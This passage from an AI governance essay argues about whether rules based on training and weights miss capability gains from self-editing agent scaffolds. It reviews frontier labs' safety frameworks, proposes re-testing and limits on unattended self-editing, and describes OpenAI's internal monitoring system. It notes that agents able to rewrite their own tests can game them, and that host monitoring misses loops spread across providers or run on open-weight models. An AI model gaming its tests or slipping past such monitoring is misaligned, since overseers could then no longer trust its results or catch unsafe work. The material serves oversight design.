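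But this objection matters only if the search finds a scaffold that scores higher than those the reviewers had already tested. OpenHands, a human-built scaffold, did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same model, so reviewers who had used OpenHands would have learned nothing new from the Darwin Gödel Machine's result. The objection is stronger for ARC-AGI-3, where the rewritten scaffolds clearly beat a good human-built one.

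A scaffold can also outlast the model it was made for. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench scaffold also worked well with a newer model, so a team could keep a good scaffold and attach it to each new model on the day of release. However, every new model comes from training, and a weight-based rule could already require a review then. Reviewers would miss what the new model can do with the team's scaffold only if they had no equally good one, which could easily happen when an outside team keeps its scaffold private. The scaffold also has to work with the new model, and the one from the Polyglot search hardly did.

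Frozen systems can also speed up later training, as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini by about 1 percent. Whether this undermines a training threshold depends on what the threshold counts. AlphaEvolve made much the same arithmetic run faster, which saves time but barely changes the number of operations, so a limit on operations would still apply. A training method that needed fewer operations would weaken that limit, because a developer could then build an equally capable model without reaching it. There is much less evidence that frozen agents can find such methods.

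These objections justify adding a check on scaffolds, but they don't show that governments could do without limits on training. The case for a weight-based rule to prevent runaway improvement is reasonably good. Its main gap is that the limit on how far an agent can improve with a fixed model hasn't been measured. Such a rule is too narrow to keep safety assessments up to date.

### When developers test their models again

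Several AI companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they test for and respond to severe risks. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that under these frameworks, companies already test models with good scaffolds but schedule new assessments mostly around training. This is only partly true of the frameworks' current versions.

The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a public Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, the company must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both conditions refer to a model, so if a new scaffold made an existing model much more capable, Anthropic would have to decide whether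 they applied. If it decided that they did not, the public might wait up to six months for the next report.

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* lists two other triggers for Anthropic, a fourfold increase in "effective compute" and six months of accumulated improvements after training. Neither is in the July policy's rules on timing, and both probably date from before the company rewrote the policy in February 2026.

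Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in April 2026, comes closest to what *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* describes. According to the paper, the framework ties a new assessment to the end of a post-training run, the training that follows a model's main training. The assessment uses suitable scaffolds and extra computation to estimate what people will probably build with the model.

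OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to covering scaffolds. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold and that existing safeguards do not address. Its examples include an agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only OpenAI's staff use it, and a significant new feature that makes an earlier assessment out of date. A rewritten scaffold could meet either description without any training, but OpenAI decides whether it does.

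In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU law. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI will update its risk report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. Further training can be the cause, but so can a serious incident or a riskier way of building the model into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach, and in August the company announced that it would revise it.

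Anthropic and OpenAI also have thresholds for automated AI research that do not depend on weights. Anthropic counts its threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so a ninefold yearly increase in effective computation would become 81-fold. OpenAI sets its highest threshold at a model that can do research better than any human scientist, or at a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

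A system with a frozen model would cross these thresholds if it sped up research enough, no matter which of its parts had changed. But a speedup can be measured only after it has begun, and OpenAI calls its own speed criterion a "lagging indicator".

Crossing a threshold does not always stop development. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The 2026 policy promises delays in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead over its competitors.

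### Re-testing after a scaffold change

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes monitoring whether a scaffold is expanding what an agent can do, as well as whether the weights have changed. A loop that only takes more samples would raise little concern, but one that rewrites its own tools or the way it divides up tasks would warrant another review.

Whoever runs the agent is best placed to check this, because they have the code and can compare versions automatically. An outside auditor would need the same records. Inspect, an open-source testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute, shows that keeping such records is feasible. It describes each scaffold in files that list the agent's tools and software environment, so an auditor can see what changed between tests. But it does not track whether the agent extends its own abilities during a test.

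Comparing versions costs little, but testing them can be expensive. Running a $350 test of 60 tasks on each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 new agents would cost $28,000, more than the whole search cost. A rule could reduce the expense by requiring a test only before someone deploys a new version, or only when a short trial shows a large gain.

This check would miss scaffolds that nobody reports, including those of small teams that rent a model. It would also catch much harmless work, such as a shop tuning its prompts or a company updating its coding tools. The OnCorps researchers expect false alarms, because a scaffold can expand without bringing further gains. They also acknowledge having no clear test for expansion. For example, writing a test for a program is ordinary reasoning, but running the test can work like a new tool, because the agent can then check fixes that it could not check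 before.

### Testing with the best available scaffold

A regulator could instead keep training as the trigger and require a more thorough test. OpenAI already tries to measure what a determined attacker could get out of a model. It uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and the best available scaffolds. It treats the result as a lower bound because better scaffolds may appear later.

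The developer can run these tests before release, and an outside evaluator can repeat them with access to the model and a suitable scaffold. Existing scaffolds cost little to try. Searching for a better one might cost tens of thousands of dollars per benchmark, which a company that trains leading models can afford. But a search requires a score that can be computed quickly and often. Some of OpenAI's more thorough checks involve human experts or laboratory studies, and nobody could repeat those for dozens of candidate scaffolds.

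Developers do not always use even the simple methods. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked step-by-step prompting or choosing the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low (policy change log, Anthropic 2026).

Developers can allow for future scaffolds by adding a safety margin, so that a model needs stronger safeguards before its test score reaches the danger level. It is hard to know how large the margin should be. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy mentioned a sixfold buffer, but the company concluded that it could not confidently predict such buffers with its techniques. In February 2026, it wrote that it was becoming harder and more subjective to rule out that a model had reached the company's threshold for AI research.

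Of the possible additions to a weight-based rule, this one interferes least with harmless work, because it applies only to the few companies that train powerful models and requires nothing of a business that tunes its prompts. It cannot detect a better scaffold invented after the test, so it works best if the test is repeated at regular intervals.

### Limiting unattended self-editing

Another option is to limit how long an agent may edit itself without a person's approval. Anthropic's policy has a related requirement that its Risk Reports cover any internal model the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research, but it does not limit that research.

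If a person had to approve every new version, the Darwin Gödel Machine's two-week search of 80 rounds would have required nearly six approvals a day. At an hour each, that would have been a full-time job. Faster searches would need more reviewers or have to wait for them. The operator could build the approval requirement into the program, but an outside inspector would need complete logs to confirm that nobody had removed it.

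A limit on the number of rounds would probably fail to prevent much of the gain, because improvements tend to come early. Xu's searches lasted only five rounds and still raised two models' scores by about five points. A reviewer may also approve changes without understanding them. A rule about unattended loops would hardly affect improvement that runs through a whole research organisation, because that always involves people. The same rule could restrict automatic prompt tuning and programs that optimise ordinary software, unless it covered only agents above some level of capability.

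Limiting which parts of itself an agent can edit may be more useful. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* warns that a system allowed to rewrite its own tests can game them instead of improving. A rule could require keeping tests, logs and access permissions outside the agent's control. The Darwin Gödel Machine already kept its outer program fixed, so such a rule would not prevent useful research. The rule would make the other checks more trustworthy but would not limit how capable the agent becomes.

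### Monitoring by the model's host

The company that runs a model can observe much more than a chip inspector can. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company expanded its internal monitoring after a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's first response was to stop running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It thus treated the use of a trained model as a risk in itself.

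In the new system, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every token. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert suggests a serious security violation, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

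OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computation as running the monitored models. If a provider raised its prices in proportion, a $22,000 scaffold search would cost about $4,400 more. Anthropic plans similar monitoring of its own AI development, with the goal of "eyes on everything." Under its policy, the company would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems.

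Neither system was designed to regulate scaffolds. OpenAI looks for behaviour such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, and the monitoring it describes covers its own training, tests and internal use. To detect self-editing by customers, a host would have to look for agents that receive their own source code and send back changes. Such requests would look much like those of a human developer using AI to improve an agent, so the host would flag a lot of ordinary software work. Customers would also have to accept closer inspection of their code.

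A single host may also see only part of the process. The Darwin Gödel Machine's search on SWE-bench used OpenAI's o1 to choose what to change and Anthropic's Claude to write the code, so neither company could have followed the whole loop from its own records. When someone runs an open-weight model on their own machines, no outside host sees any of the process.

### An experiment with a fixed model

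How much these extra checks matter depends partly on whether a better scaffold lets a fixed model solve new problems or only solve the same ones sooner. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* proposes an experiment to test this, but it has not been run. It would add abilities to a fixed model's scaffold one at a time and compare four versions of the agent: one without tools, one that can run tests, one that can also search code, and one that can also write and keep its own tools.

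Every version attempts the same tasks and completes every round, even after it has solved a task, so that later rounds are not left with only the harder tasks. For each version the researchers would record the average gain per round, and also the "coverage", the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. If *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 when attempt *j* at task *i* passes and 0 when it fails, the coverage over *N* tasks is

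$$\text{coverage}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(x_{i1}, \dots, x_{ik})$$

Some made-up results show how to read it:

| Scaffold | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 20% | 38% | 40% |
| Can run tests | 32% | 40% | 40% |
| Can also search code | 36% | 52% | 55% |

Here, being able to run tests lets the agent solve tasks in fewer attempts, but doesn't increase the number of tasks it can solve given enough attempts. Being able to search code does increase that number, so coverage flattens out at a higher level.

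The researchers predict that gains will shrink and coverage will level off for the first three scaffolds. Only the agent that writes its own tools could show a plateau that rises during a run. If coverage were the same for all four, checking the weights alone would miss nothing on these scaffolds. The hypothesis would also fail if every version slowed down as human programmers do, whatever its abilities.

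People supply the tools in the second and third versions, so a rise there would show only that tools help, which few researchers doubt. The last step is the one that matters for self-editing. An agent that writes tools may use far more computation per attempt, so the versions should have equal computation as well as equal numbers of attempts. Coverage also depends on the quality of the tests, and a limited number of attempts can give only a lower bound on what the agent can solve.

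The experiment would take 4,400 runs, with 20 attempts at each of 55 tasks using each of four scaffolds. At the roughly $6 per task that the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers paid, one round would cost about $26,000, and four rounds up to four times as much. If the agent's self-written tools never raised coverage, one thorough test of each new model might be enough for tasks like these. If they did raise it, regulators could use the size of the increase as a first estimate of the safety margin to add.
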